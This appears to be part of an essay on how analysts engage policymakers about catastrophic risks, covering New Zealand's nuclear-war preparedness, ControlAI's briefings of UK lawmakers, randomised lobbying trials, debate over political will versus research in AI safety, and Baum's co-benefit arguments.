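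The first theme was scepticism. Respondents across different technologies and institutions thought that existing governance was inadequate, and several expected it to improve only after a disaster. In late 2019, one senior government adviser feared that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something happened, much as the United States rethought its security after September 11.

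The second theme, realism, covers most of the obstacles to action that respondents described. States compete for economic and military advantage, and a country that regulates a technology may drive the business elsewhere. Public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments treat each emergency as a surprise. International civil servants respond to their mandates, the news and rival agencies that might get a bigger budget. Some of the neglect is less calculated. One respondent compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next thing.

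Respondents were more hopeful about the third theme, influence. One had helped a congressional staff member make a small wording change in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of one catastrophic risk, even though the member of Congress did not really care about the issue or understand it. Several respondents saw the most promise in the fourth theme, governance outside government through codes of conduct, research funders, companies and investors.

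Nathan and Hyams separate obstacles that arise almost by accident, such as crowded agendas and unfamiliar vocabulary, from those rooted in elections and rivalry between states. This is close to the distinction between difficult actions and impossible ones. For example, a respondent who worked on health security described a health ministry asking the treasury for money for "preparedness". The treasury wants to know what that means and what return it will get, but the term has no standard definition for budget purposes. An analyst who hears this can define the term and estimate the return before the meeting with a little extra work, but better drafting won't stop two great powers from competing.

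Nathan and Hyams say that their 16 interviews cannot support general claims about policymakers. Even a random sample of that size would be weak evidence of how common a view is. If it split evenly on a question, the true share among all policymakers could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. If one policymaker in ten knew of an obstacle, nobody would mention it in almost one such sample in five (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). Their sample was not random, and it included few technologists, whom they suggest studying next.

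The number of people an analyst needs to interview depends on the question, though. Sixteen is too few to learn what share of officials would support a new treaty, but one well-placed official may be enough to learn that a treasury will reject a budget request with an undefined word in it. The invented ministry is like the treasury example, since the analyst only has to find the person who knows whether A is possible.

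### Planning for nuclear war in New Zealand

New Zealand has no nuclear weapons and is far from the most likely targets, so its government has little influence over whether a nuclear war happens, but it can prepare to feed people afterwards. Baum and Barrett point out that such preparations, including food stockpiles and spare capacity in supply chains, help in many catastrophes. Analysts can therefore recommend them without first deciding which catastrophe is most likely.

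New Zealand's Nuclear Impacts Study of 1987 involved government officials and 300 industry experts, and included a public survey and role plays with citizens. The Public Health Communication Centre, a research group there, found that nobody had done anything nearly as sophisticated in the following 35 years.

Meanwhile, the answers went out of date. Wren Green, the study's lead author, argued in a 2024 update for the Toda Peace Institute that digital technology now makes it harder for the country to adapt after a nuclear war. What a telephone engineer said in 1986 about keeping the lines open, for example, would be of limited use to a planner today.

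Matt Boyd, founder of the consultancy Adapt Research, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago, returned to the question in the Aotearoa NZ Catastrophe Resilience Project (NZCat), which philanthropists funded. The team interviewed experts in a range of fields about what would fail after a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere and what might help. It also opened a survey to anyone with expert knowledge of New Zealand's transport, energy, food, water or trade. According to Adapt Research, the team engaged stakeholders and experts through 2023 and presented the results that October at a public webinar, where a panel of experts discussed them.

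The project concluded that the main danger to New Zealand from such a war would be a nuclear winter that reduced harvests, combined with a long breakdown in trade that cut off industrial supplies, including fuel for farm machinery. New Zealand uses more than 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year and has about 21 days' supply in the country at any time. Although it exports a great deal of food, it could therefore have trouble harvesting food and moving it to its own cities.

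In *Submission to the New Zealand Government*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues asked for a public assessment of all national risks and an official to oversee it. They also distinguished between making existing infrastructure resilient and building infrastructure that the country lacks but would need in a catastrophe, such as biofuel plants, coastal shipping and stockpiles of seed. This distinction affects whom a government should consult. If it invites only the owners of existing infrastructure, nobody will represent the infrastructure that has yet to be built.

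Experts helped NZCat identify weaknesses and possible remedies, so they were involved earlier than the ministry in the invented example, where the analyst had already listed the three actions. But the project's published summaries do not show which measures came from which interviews, so it is hard to say how different the recommendations would have been if Boyd and Wilson had relied on published research alone.

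The government was slow to respond. Its energy ministry commissioned a study of fuel security, published in 2025, but in August that year the prime minister's department left global catastrophic risks out of its draft briefing on long-term hazards. Boyd and Wilson criticised the omission in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (2025). Their suggestions included a minimum reserve of liquid fuel for critical sectors such as farming and transport.

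A few months later, conflict in the Middle East threatened the oil trade through the Strait of Hormuz. The government approved up to NZ$21.6 million to refurbish two storage tanks at Marsden Point. In July, Xinhua's *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks* (2026) reported that the tanks were in use, just over three months after the approval. In October, the New Zealand Government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026) announced that the diesel reserve would continue until August 2027. It holds about 90 million litres, or roughly nine days of normal consumption.

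So the government did act on the weakness NZCat had emphasised, but probably because of the crisis. Ministers cited the conflict in the Middle East as the reason for the reserve. In May 2026, in Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Boyd complained that the team had published on the problem in 2023 and that the foreign ministry had modelled this scenario in July 2025. Boyd was still calling for an independent commissioner for catastrophic risk. The new reserve suits a temporary interruption much better than the collapse of trade after a nuclear war, which could last for years. Under the present agreement, the reserve will be gone before the end of 2027.

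Secrecy makes it hard to know what else the government has prepared. RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that New Zealanders did not know whether a national plan for nuclear war existed, because the information was classified. Outside analysts may therefore be proposing measures that are already in a classified plan, or assuming that someone has dealt with a problem that nobody has examined.

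### Why answers mislead

Interviews are probably less accurate than the example assumed, because an official has little reason to tell a friendly visitor that an idea is hopeless and can easily call it "very interesting" instead. In the invented example, a polite but false yes leads the analyst to buy A and B, which gets 3, when B and C would have gotten 5. If q is one half, and officials who cannot adopt A say half the time that they can, the informed choice is worth 6.5 on average instead of 7. Analysts can test a polite yes by asking for something that takes effort, such as written comments on a draft or an introduction to whoever controls the budget.

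A false no is worse in this case, because the analyst gives up A when it would have worked and gets 5 instead of 9. If officials who could adopt A deny that they could half the time, the analyst gains nothing from the interviews. Officials may well do this to protect their territory, for instance if A would give a rival department a say in their work. One of Nathan and Hyams's respondents said that "turf battles" defeat even the loveliest new system. Nathan and Hyams also noticed that new institutions to represent the future, an idea popular with academics, did not come up naturally in the interviews, and that respondents looked for reform mostly outside government. Respondents may have been right that reform is easiest there, but they may also have preferred reforms that did not affect them.

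Putting the same question to a former official or another ministry helps, because their interests differ. Confidentiality also helps. The Cambridge researchers held their workshop on biological weapons under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

The choice of respondents can bias the results even if everyone is candid. Nathan and Hyams started from people they trusted, and Adapt Research invited anyone with relevant expertise to fill in the NZCat survey. Both are sensible ways to find knowledgeable people quickly, but someone who thinks planning for nuclear winter is absurd is less likely to spend an hour discussing it, and may still sit on the committee that decides. Analysts should record who refused to talk and make a particular effort to reach the people most likely to say no, such as treasury officials.

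People are also poor at predicting what they will do. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than nine in ten of those that replied said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the front desk, but an analyst who writes to a ministry has the same problem, since the official who replies may not be the one who acts. Some staff predictions about a British campaign on AI risk also proved wrong.

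Asking what an institution did last time is usually more reliable than asking what it would do next time, though a crisis can make past behavior a poor predictor. In 2025, a New Zealand official could have cited years of inaction as evidence that the government would not pay to store more diesel, yet within a year it was paying. An action that is impossible today should be left out of the current budget, but its design and costs are worth keeping on file.

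## Briefing lawmakers and officials

In a September 2000 Salon interview, *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what’s rotten in Russia*, Gorbachev said that American and Russian models had shown how destructive a nuclear winter would be, and that knowing this was "a great stimulus to us" to act. The interview contains some of the best testimony for the direct approach, in which analysts present a risk to decision-makers as a reason to act on it. Large cuts in nuclear weapons came after Gorbachev, then the Soviet leader, learned of the risk, but it is harder to say how far the research caused them.

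### What Gorbachev's testimony can support

Gorbachev had said something similar in a 1994 interview, quoted in Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, in which he recalled taking charge of the Soviet arsenal and mentioned having known the report on nuclear winter. The two interviews are decent evidence that the research reached Gorbachev and that he understood it, but weaker evidence about what he would have done without it. By the 2000 interview he headed an environmental organisation, and the question was partly about the environment, so nuclear winter was a natural thing to bring up.

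Zubok, a historian, describes several other causes. Gorbachev wanted to reform the Soviet economy and could not do so while the arms race consumed so much of it. He feared that an American missile defence would start another round. The April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station made disarmament a moral question for the leadership, and meetings with Western leaders made Gorbachev less afraid of the West. The Politburo already wanted arms talks when Gorbachev took office, and had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war. Zubok gives most weight to the reform programme.

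The timing also suggests that the research alone was not enough. American scientists published it in 1983 and Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, but Zubok places the turning point in the autumn of 1986, after Chernobyl. Margaret Thatcher had access to the same research but still rejected a world without nuclear weapons as a dangerous utopia. Nuclear winter was probably one of several causes, and nobody can say how much it contributed.

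Gorbachev was also unusually well placed to hear about nuclear winter. According to KAUST's *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022), Carl Sagan organised two conferences in 1983 that included a televised discussion with Soviet scientists, who then published results that agreed with the American ones. These results were weaker confirmation than they seemed, because the Soviet work derived almost entirely from American ideas, data and models, according to the CIA's intelligence assessment *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*. But they gave the finding Soviet supporters, and Gorbachev later took scientists such as the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov into his inner group of advisers.

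### A briefing, step by step

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how a ControlAI policy adviser approached the briefings.

To get meetings, García Martínez first approached parliamentarians who were known to be interested in AI, which was slow, and then wrote to the others. More of them than expected accepted a 45-minute briefing, perhaps because they had little help with the subject. A member of parliament (MP) typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly deal with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. García Martínez kept writing to those who did not reply, because silence did not necessarily mean refusal, and reports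 that nobody got angry.

In the United States, at least, political donations affect how senior an official comes to a meeting. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with a liberal campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices in 2013 to meet some of its local members, all of them political donors, about a bill to ban a chemical. The group told a random third of the offices that these members were donors and the rest only that they were constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff took part in 12.5% of the cases where the office knew about the donations, and in 2.4% of the others. Knowing about the donations made little difference to whether an office granted any meeting, since roughly half in each group did.

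A group without donors will probably meet junior staff. García Martínez thinks these meetings are worthwhile because staffers ask more questions than their employers, admit what they don't understand, and decide what to pass on to them.

Next, campaigners need a source that the listener will believe, because they have little authority of their own to tell an MP that AI might kill everyone. García Martínez shows parliamentarians the signatures on a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies. Some parliamentarians suspect the company heads of exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to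 do the same.

García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small tasks. One staffer said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. The briefings avoid jargon and use phrases that politicians can repeat to constituents, such as that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train a system without programming each of its abilities.

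More detail does not help if the disagreement is about something else. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. In such cases, García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. OpenAI's board would be a useful example because it dismissed the company's chief executive but had to reinstate him within a week.

The briefing also needs a specific request. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask what they could do about the problem, since they could go home fully aware of it and still not know what to do. ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a public statement that acknowledged the risk of extinction and called for targeted regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Making a request also helps the briefer tell whether a parliamentarian agrees or is just being polite.

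The last step is to follow up. García Martínez ends meetings by asking which colleague might be interested, and asks for an introduction if that person is hard to reach. Later conversations can move from the problem to specific measures. As more parliamentarians understood the issue, ControlAI began arguing for a ban on superintelligence.

ControlAI revised its examples and arguments according to what worked with parliamentarians, but it kept the word "extinction" in its statement when staffers and MPs predicted that nobody would sign it. Their prediction was wrong. Still, if engagement means that a listener's answer could change the request, this part of the campaign was closer to lobbying.

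### What followed in Parliament

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three backed the statement. By February 2026 there had been more than 140 briefings, and the statement had more than 100 supporters. Some of them may have signed after talking to a colleague or to someone else at ControlAI, so dividing supporters by briefings would not give a reliable success rate.

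In September of that year, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said that the bill was not the right approach but that it was exploring future interventions, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, attributes a similar bill from American lawmakers to growing fears that AI would escape human control.

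In the same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, citing human rights concerns and gaps in existing legislation, a different argument from ControlAI's. *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (The News International, 2026) also mentions a market panic over fears of extinction from AI, so parliamentarians had other reasons to think about the subject.

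The campaign can therefore point to signatures, debates and a bill proposing what it wanted, but not to a change in the law. Signing a statement takes a minute and is not binding, so an MP who signs may still vote with the government against a ban. Even a ban in Britain would not stop American and Chinese developers from continuing at home.

It is also unclear how many of the signatures the briefings caused, because the one-in-three figure has no comparison group. People who accept a briefing on AI risk are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email, and some might have signed after reading a one-page letter instead.

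ControlAI could have measured its campaign's effect with little extra effort by randomising the order of its invitations. Suppose it had a list of 600 parliamentarians, invited 300 chosen at random in the spring and left the others until the autumn. If 60 of the first 300 accepted a briefing and a third of those signed, it would have 20 signatures. If five of the other 300 signed before being invited, the campaign would have caused about 15 signatures, or one for every four briefings instead of one for every three. Parliamentarians talk to one another, so some of those five might have signed because of the campaign. The comparison would then understate the campaign's effect, but it would still be much better than having no comparison.

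### Randomised trials on ordinary bills

Political scientists have run such comparisons on less dramatic subjects. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four trials, the most relevant of which took place in a southern US state in 2016 and concerned 16 bills to benefit veterans. A "lobbyist", a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who campaigned on the issue, met some legislators face to face. A member of the legislature's own staff met others and gave them the same information. The researchers then counted how often legislators cosponsored the bills, adding their names in public support.

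Legislators cosponsored 16.3% of the time in the control group, 13.5% when the veteran was assigned to brief them on the bill, and 26.7% when the staffer was. The staffer's figure is inflated because, by chance, the staffer was assigned more often to two bills that were popular anyway. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated that the staffer raised cosponsorship by 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about −2 to 10 points, so this trial alone cannot show that the staffer had any effect. An earlier trial with the same staffer found an increase of about 5 points, which makes a real effect more likely.

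The veteran's result shows why a comparison group matters. A campaign that knew only the 13.5% figure could report that its briefings won support about one time in seven, even though the rate of support was slightly higher in the control group, which received no briefings.

In the other three trials, professional lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators in a northeastern state and asked them to post on Twitter in support of education funding. Legislators who received the lobbyists' research were no more likely to post than those who did not. In two of these trials the control group also received the request, so the comparison tested the effect of the research report rather than the effect of being contacted. Very few legislators posted in any group. Lobbying legislators two years in a row did not seem to make them more likely to post either, but the groups compared had one post in 85 cases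 and two in 85, too few to learn much from.

Researchers who were not lobbying had better results. For *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups in 2019. In one group, trained staff asked each office what it wanted to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers who could answer. The control offices received publicly available research material.

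Over the following six months, 23% more of the matched offices than of the control offices introduced a bill containing research language. This figure counts offices rather than bills, and the matched offices were no more likely to introduce child and family bills overall. The measure is fairly broad, because it includes bills that only called for a new study. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* reports that behavioural health bills citing scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law, but bills with better prospects may attract more careful drafting.

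Even an email from researchers can affect what legislators say publicly. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested fact sheets that researchers emailed to state legislators on health committees during the Covid-19 pandemic. Legislators assigned to receive the fact sheets wrote 24% more social media posts that used research language about Covid-19 than the control group did.

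The largest effect on a vote came from calls from constituents. In a 2011 experiment in Michigan, callers phoned members of the public about a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies and offered to connect them to their state legislator's office. The researchers randomly chose which legislators to target, and being targeted raised the probability that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage points.

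| Trial | Who spoke | What they offered or asked for | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley and colleagues | Researchers, in arranged meetings | Answers to the office's own questions | Offices introducing a bill with research language | 23% more offices |
| Scott and colleagues | Researchers, by email | Fact sheets | Posts with research language on Covid-19 | 24% more posts |
| Camp and colleagues, veterans' bills | Citizen advocate, in person | Information on bills | Cosponsorship | −1.2 points, indistinguishable from zero |
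| Camp and colleagues, veterans' bills | Legislative staffer, in person | The same information | Cosponsorship | +4.0 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| Camp and colleagues, education funding | Professional lobbyists, by email | Research and a request to post | Public posts of support | No detectable effect |
| Michigan | Constituents, by telephone | A request to vote for a bill | Votes | About +12 points |

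### Why the results differ

The messenger probably explains part of the pattern. Legislators expect lobbyists to leave out inconvenient facts, while a staffer who misled them would soon lose their trust. Constituents can influence legislators without expertise because they vote. The veterans' trial is the only one of these that changed the speaker while keeping the information the same. The gap between staffer and advocate was about 5 points, with a standard error of nearly 4, which is suggestive but could be chance.

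What advocates ask of an office also matters. Crowley and colleagues started with the office's questions and asked for nothing in return, whereas the college lobbyists chose the subject and asked for a favour. Lawmakers find it easier to accept help with a bill they already plan to write than to take up someone else's cause.

Finally, the trials measured different things. Putting research language into a bill does not require a legislator to change position, but cosponsoring or voting for one may. Crowley and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with those of the lobbying trials. Information can change how legislators write about an issue without changing what they support. The Michigan callers changed votes, but they were constituents asking for one clear action on a bill that was about to be voted on.

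ControlAI most resembles the citizen advocate because it is an outsider with a cause and briefs people in person. It has tried to make up for this by showing other people's signatures and citing opinion polls. The trials suggest that it might do better still if parliamentary staff or constituents gave some of its briefings, though no trial tested this for AI.

### From local bills to catastrophes

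The lobbying trials and the Michigan trial involved bills already drafted or items already in the budget. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more earlier, when people are setting the agenda or writing the first draft. Work on catastrophic risk is often at that stage. A 45-minute briefing could also teach more to a legislator who has never heard a serious account of AI risk than to one who has already heard about veterans' benefits many times, so the effect on awareness may be larger than in these trials.

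Briefings probably have less effect on laws about catastrophic risk than on laws to help veterans. Few people oppose help for veterans, but arms makers, AI companies and allied governments may all object to a measure against catastrophic risk, and some can pay for campaigns against its supporters. The benefit of a successful measure is also hard for voters to see, because the disaster it prevents never happens.

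The value of extra support also depends on how much support a bill already has. In a legislature of 100 members, 12 extra votes would pass a bill that had 45 supporters. A bill that had ten would still fail, though the extra votes might encourage its supporters to try again. A state anti-bullying bill can be close to a majority when the calls begin, whereas a ban on superintelligence that the government opposes is usually far from a majority.

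Averages can also hide the most valuable successes. A trial on 200 legislators measures their average response, but one official who changes an alert procedure may reduce the risk more than all of them. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described a small wording change that directed money to research on a catastrophic risk. Such a success would hardly affect the average. A trial cannot easily test an approach to one official, so analysts still need cases like Gorbachev's, even though they are ambiguous.

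### Political will or more research?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (July 2026) that AI safety needs more advocates. CeSIA does this kind of work, and Segerie tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

Segerie mainly argues that governments and companies are not using measures that researchers have already developed. For example, according to the essay, no government requires companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check orders for anything dangerous. The rating group SaferAI gave the best AI company 35% for its risk management, and estimated that a company using every good practice found in the industry would score 59%. More papers would not close that gap if nobody makes companies act on existing research.

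Segerie attributes this to low awareness, estimating that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. In the United States, 40 members of Congress, or about 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, but Segerie counts only about three who push for safety at some personal sacrifice. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

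American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Segerie would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher, and points to what one campaigner did for ControlAI in Canada. The campaigner assembled a cross-party group of MPs who signed ControlAI's statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

Some of the essay's supporting figures changed after readers looked at them. The essay used AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a strong international agreement could lower the chance of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. Greenblatt commented that the reduction would now be much smaller, and Segerie raised the lower figure to 19%, still a reduction of more than half. These are one person's guesses about what a good agreement would achieve, and they don't measure the chance that more briefings would produce one.

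Segerie also reported that only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI mentioned "takeover". A reader who searched for the idea instead of the word found concerns about loss of control, or similar concerns, in 108 of them (7%). Segerie replied that very few of the ones Segerie had checked discussed extinction or human disempowerment. Still, the larger count makes the policymakers and campaigners involved seem more aware than the essay had suggested.

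The most serious objection is that the existing measures may not be enough. Segerie concedes that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. If that is true, even politicians willing to act would lack part of what they needed. Segerie answers that incident reports and outside testing would at least reveal when current methods were failing, and that political action could give researchers more time. This is a good case for requiring those measures now, but research would become the bottleneck again soon after governments adopted them.

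Others fear that advocacy will lead to bad laws. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that acting early could lock in the wrong rules. Segerie thinks that this disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is, since a poor law is worth accepting if it avoids a large chance of disaster. This is only partly right. A law could also make the catastrophe more likely, for instance by concentrating control over AI in fewer hands, so someone has to study that risk before the briefing.

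A more practical worry is that campaigners lose the trust that gets them invited to briefings. The contrast between the veteran and the staffer is weak evidence for this. Segerie accepts the problem and proposes that some organisations campaign openly while others advise from inside.

Governments may act only after a disaster anyway, as several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees expected. New Zealand's diesel reserve is a small example. Segerie replies that a crisis leads to good policy only if officials already understand what is happening and have a plan to adopt. The reserve partly supports Segerie's point too, because it was a temporary fix rather than the long-term preparation Boyd and Wilson had asked for.

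Segerie also doubts that one meeting changes much, citing research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie concludes that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. The lobbying trials provide no evidence that repetition helps, but they tested repetition by one lobbyist rather than by several independent people.

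Whether to fund another advocate or another researcher depends on how much each would achieve, which the ratio of 3.6 to one does not show. A field could need many researchers for each advocate and still have too few researchers. Another advocate would probably achieve more for a measure such as DNA screening, but another researcher could easily achieve more for controlling a superintelligence.

The trials also suggest that the two jobs can be combined. Crowley and colleagues got their results by sending researchers to answer lawmakers' questions, and Segerie uses an experiment on misbehaving AI systems in every presentation to policymakers. An organisation with money for one more post could hire a researcher who spends a day or two a week with legislative staff and chooses some research topics based on their questions.

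## Appealing to what stakeholders already want

*The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) argues that briefings on catastrophic risk often don't need to ask officials to care about something new, though this is what they usually do. Baum agrees with philosophers who say that a catastrophe matters most because it could spoil millions or billions of years of human history, but doubts that many people will act for that reason. One study Baum cites found that people discount lives saved in 20 years by 25% a year, and lives saved in 100 years by 8% a year. At those rates, saving one person today is worth as much as saving about 87 people in 20 years or 2,200 in a century, and people living in the year 10,000 would count for practically nothing.

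The simplest alternative is to appeal to near-term safety. Suppose a country of 60 million people faces a 0.1% chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill a tenth of them, or an average of 6,000 deaths a year. A measure that cut this risk by a tenth would save an average of 600 lives a year. Even a government that ignores the far future should be willing to pay up to $1.8 billion a year for this measure if it pays $3 million to prevent a road death. Baum and Barrett point out that catastrophic risk can matter even to people who heavily discount the future, especially if they can do a lot to reduce it.

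This argument is weaker for catastrophes that are probably decades away, since many people care little about events even that far ahead. Baum therefore also relies on co-benefits, such as lower fuel bills, and on mainstreaming, as when a town includes storm surges in its ordinary urban planning.

### Which risks this covers

Baum reviewed eight categories of risk, looking for reasons to act that do not depend on the far future and for actions requiring sacrifices so large that perhaps only the far future could justify them.

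| Category | When it could happen | Other reasons to act | Costly action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Near or far future | Money, health, happiness | A high carbon tax |
| Emerging technologies, including AI | Near future | Rules that also cover other technologies | Giving up the technology |
| Large-scale violence | Near or far future | Economic gains from peace, fewer small conflicts | Immediate nuclear disarmament |
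| Pandemics | Near or far future | Better response to ordinary outbreaks | Blockading island countries, perhaps permanently |
| Natural disasters | Near or far future | Preparation for smaller disasters | Refuges that need nothing from the surface |
| Physics experiments | Near future | Money saved by not running them | None found |
| Contact with extraterrestrials | Near or far future | Science, entertainment | None found |
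| Unknown risks | Near or far future | Supplies that help in other emergencies | Capsules sent into space, to return to survivors in the far future |

Baum concludes that people could reduce a large portion of the total risk, probably a large majority, for reasons they already have. The survey does not quite support this, because Baum identifies at least one attractive action in nearly every category but does not estimate how much of the risk those actions would remove. There could be attractive actions in every category that together reduce the total risk by only 5%. Baum acknowledges that someone still needs to quantify the reduction.

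The last column also depends on how soon a catastrophe is likely. Giving up a profitable technology looks like a sacrifice for distant generations if the danger is a century away, but someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years can justify the same sacrifice by the interests of people alive today. For the remaining actions that require sacrifice, Baum would keep the far future argument, which inspires some people.

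### Lower emissions for people who want lower bills

Climate policy provides the best examples of co-benefits. Buildings, transport and food account for much of the environmental damage people do, and people have other reasons to change all three. Baum cites a 2007 McKinsey study which found that many ways of cutting emissions, particularly more efficient buildings and transport, would save money for those who adopted them. People also rate commuting among their least happy activities, and research links diets high in meat with obesity. A city could therefore lower emissions by helping people live nearer their work, even if its council members did not believe in climate change.

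One common reason people haven't already made efficiency improvements that would pay for themselves is that a landlord would pay for the insulation while the tenant would get the lower bill. An analyst who talks to landlords will learn this fairly quickly and can ask for a rule or subsidy that deals with it.

It is less clear that talking about co-benefits wins people over. In *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015) surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries, most of them students. Participants imagined their country after it had acted on climate change and judged what would be better or worse. Those who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to act. These expectations predicted willingness to act about as well as believing climate change was important, and they also predicted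 it among people who doubted that climate change was real. Expecting less pollution and disease was the weakest predictor overall, although campaigners often mention those benefits.

These are correlations, and people who already favour climate action may expect good things from it for that reason. *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,664 Americans were each randomly assigned a text that justified climate policy by climate risk, economic benefits, stronger communities or better health. The last three justifications did not reliably raise support, even among sceptics, although parts of the experiments deliberately resembled earlier work by Bain's group that had found an effect. Bernauer and McGrath suspect that people have already heard so many arguments about climate change that one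 more makes little difference. If so, the choice of argument may matter more for less familiar risks, such as engineered pandemics.

A much larger experiment also found no average effect, but it still suggests a reason to choose arguments carefully. *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions* (Lindahl, Engström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12,325 people in six European countries. Participants read an introduction about either energy security or climate change, then rated the same three proposals on renewable energy, efficiency and energy taxes. Average support was 4.79 out of 7 with the energy introduction and 4.76 with the climate one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.32).

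The average concealed opposite effects in different groups. Compared with the energy introduction, the climate introduction raised support among people who considered climate change the most important recent crisis and lowered it among those most concerned about immigration or the economy. Lindahl and colleagues write the average effect as Σ sⱼδⱼ, where sⱼ is each group's share of the population and δⱼ is the effect on that group. In their sample, 24% put climate first and 41% put immigration or the economy first. As a hypothetical example, if the climate introduction raised support by 0.20 points in the first group, lowered it by 0.12 in the second and had no effect on anyone else, the average would hardly change. A national advertising campaign would then gain little from switching arguments, but an analyst meeting one finance minister could choose the argument that suits finance ministers.

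Health arguments have a somewhat better record. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies with 183,486 participants. Five of nine comparisons found more support for environmental policies after a health message than after an environmental one, and the other four found no difference. But in four trials that offered an action such as signing a petition, health messages made no difference in two and reduced action in the other two. An experiment on 335 members of the Canadian Parliament found no evidence that a health message produced more tweets in favour of climate action than an environmental message. The evidence is also rather weak, because only eight of the 44 randomised trials met at least three of the reviewers' five quality criteria.

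Opponents can counter a health argument too. In one American study cited in *Public Engagement with Climate Change and Health*, the health argument's effect did not hold up when people also read a message denying climate change.

Nearly all these experiments changed the reason given for a policy but not the policy itself. Baum mostly proposes choosing policies that have other benefits, which can succeed even if the messages fail. A household that insulates its roof to save money, for example, does not need to be told why it should. Bain and colleagues likewise recommend designing policies to deliver these benefits as well as talking about them.

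But real benefits do not guarantee political support. *Health co-benefits and trade-offs of carbon pricing* cites several studies finding that large estimates of health benefits had little influence on climate policy, and lists vested interests among the barriers. In 2022 the United States passed its largest climate law under the name Inflation Reduction Act, and supporters promoted it largely on jobs and energy costs. Much of the investment went to districts represented by Republicans, but a Republican Congress still cut many of the subsidies in 2025. Policies justified explicitly on climate grounds can be reversed too. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after it took effect.

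### Deterrence without nuclear winter

Governments with nuclear weapons say they need them to deter attack. Asking them to disarm to protect the world's harvests therefore means asking them to give up what they value most about the weapons. In another 2015 paper, Baum asked how these governments could keep deterring each other without risking a nuclear winter. Baum calls this approach "ethics with strategy", and it is nearly the opposite of the humanitarian argument that many states without nuclear weapons make.

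In the paper, Baum estimated that the world could have about 50 nuclear weapons without risking a catastrophic winter. He then looked for other weapons that could replace the lost deterrence with less smoke. The candidates included neutron bombs detonated at altitude, nuclear weapons designed to destroy electronics, and biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax. He called the result "winter-safe deterrence".

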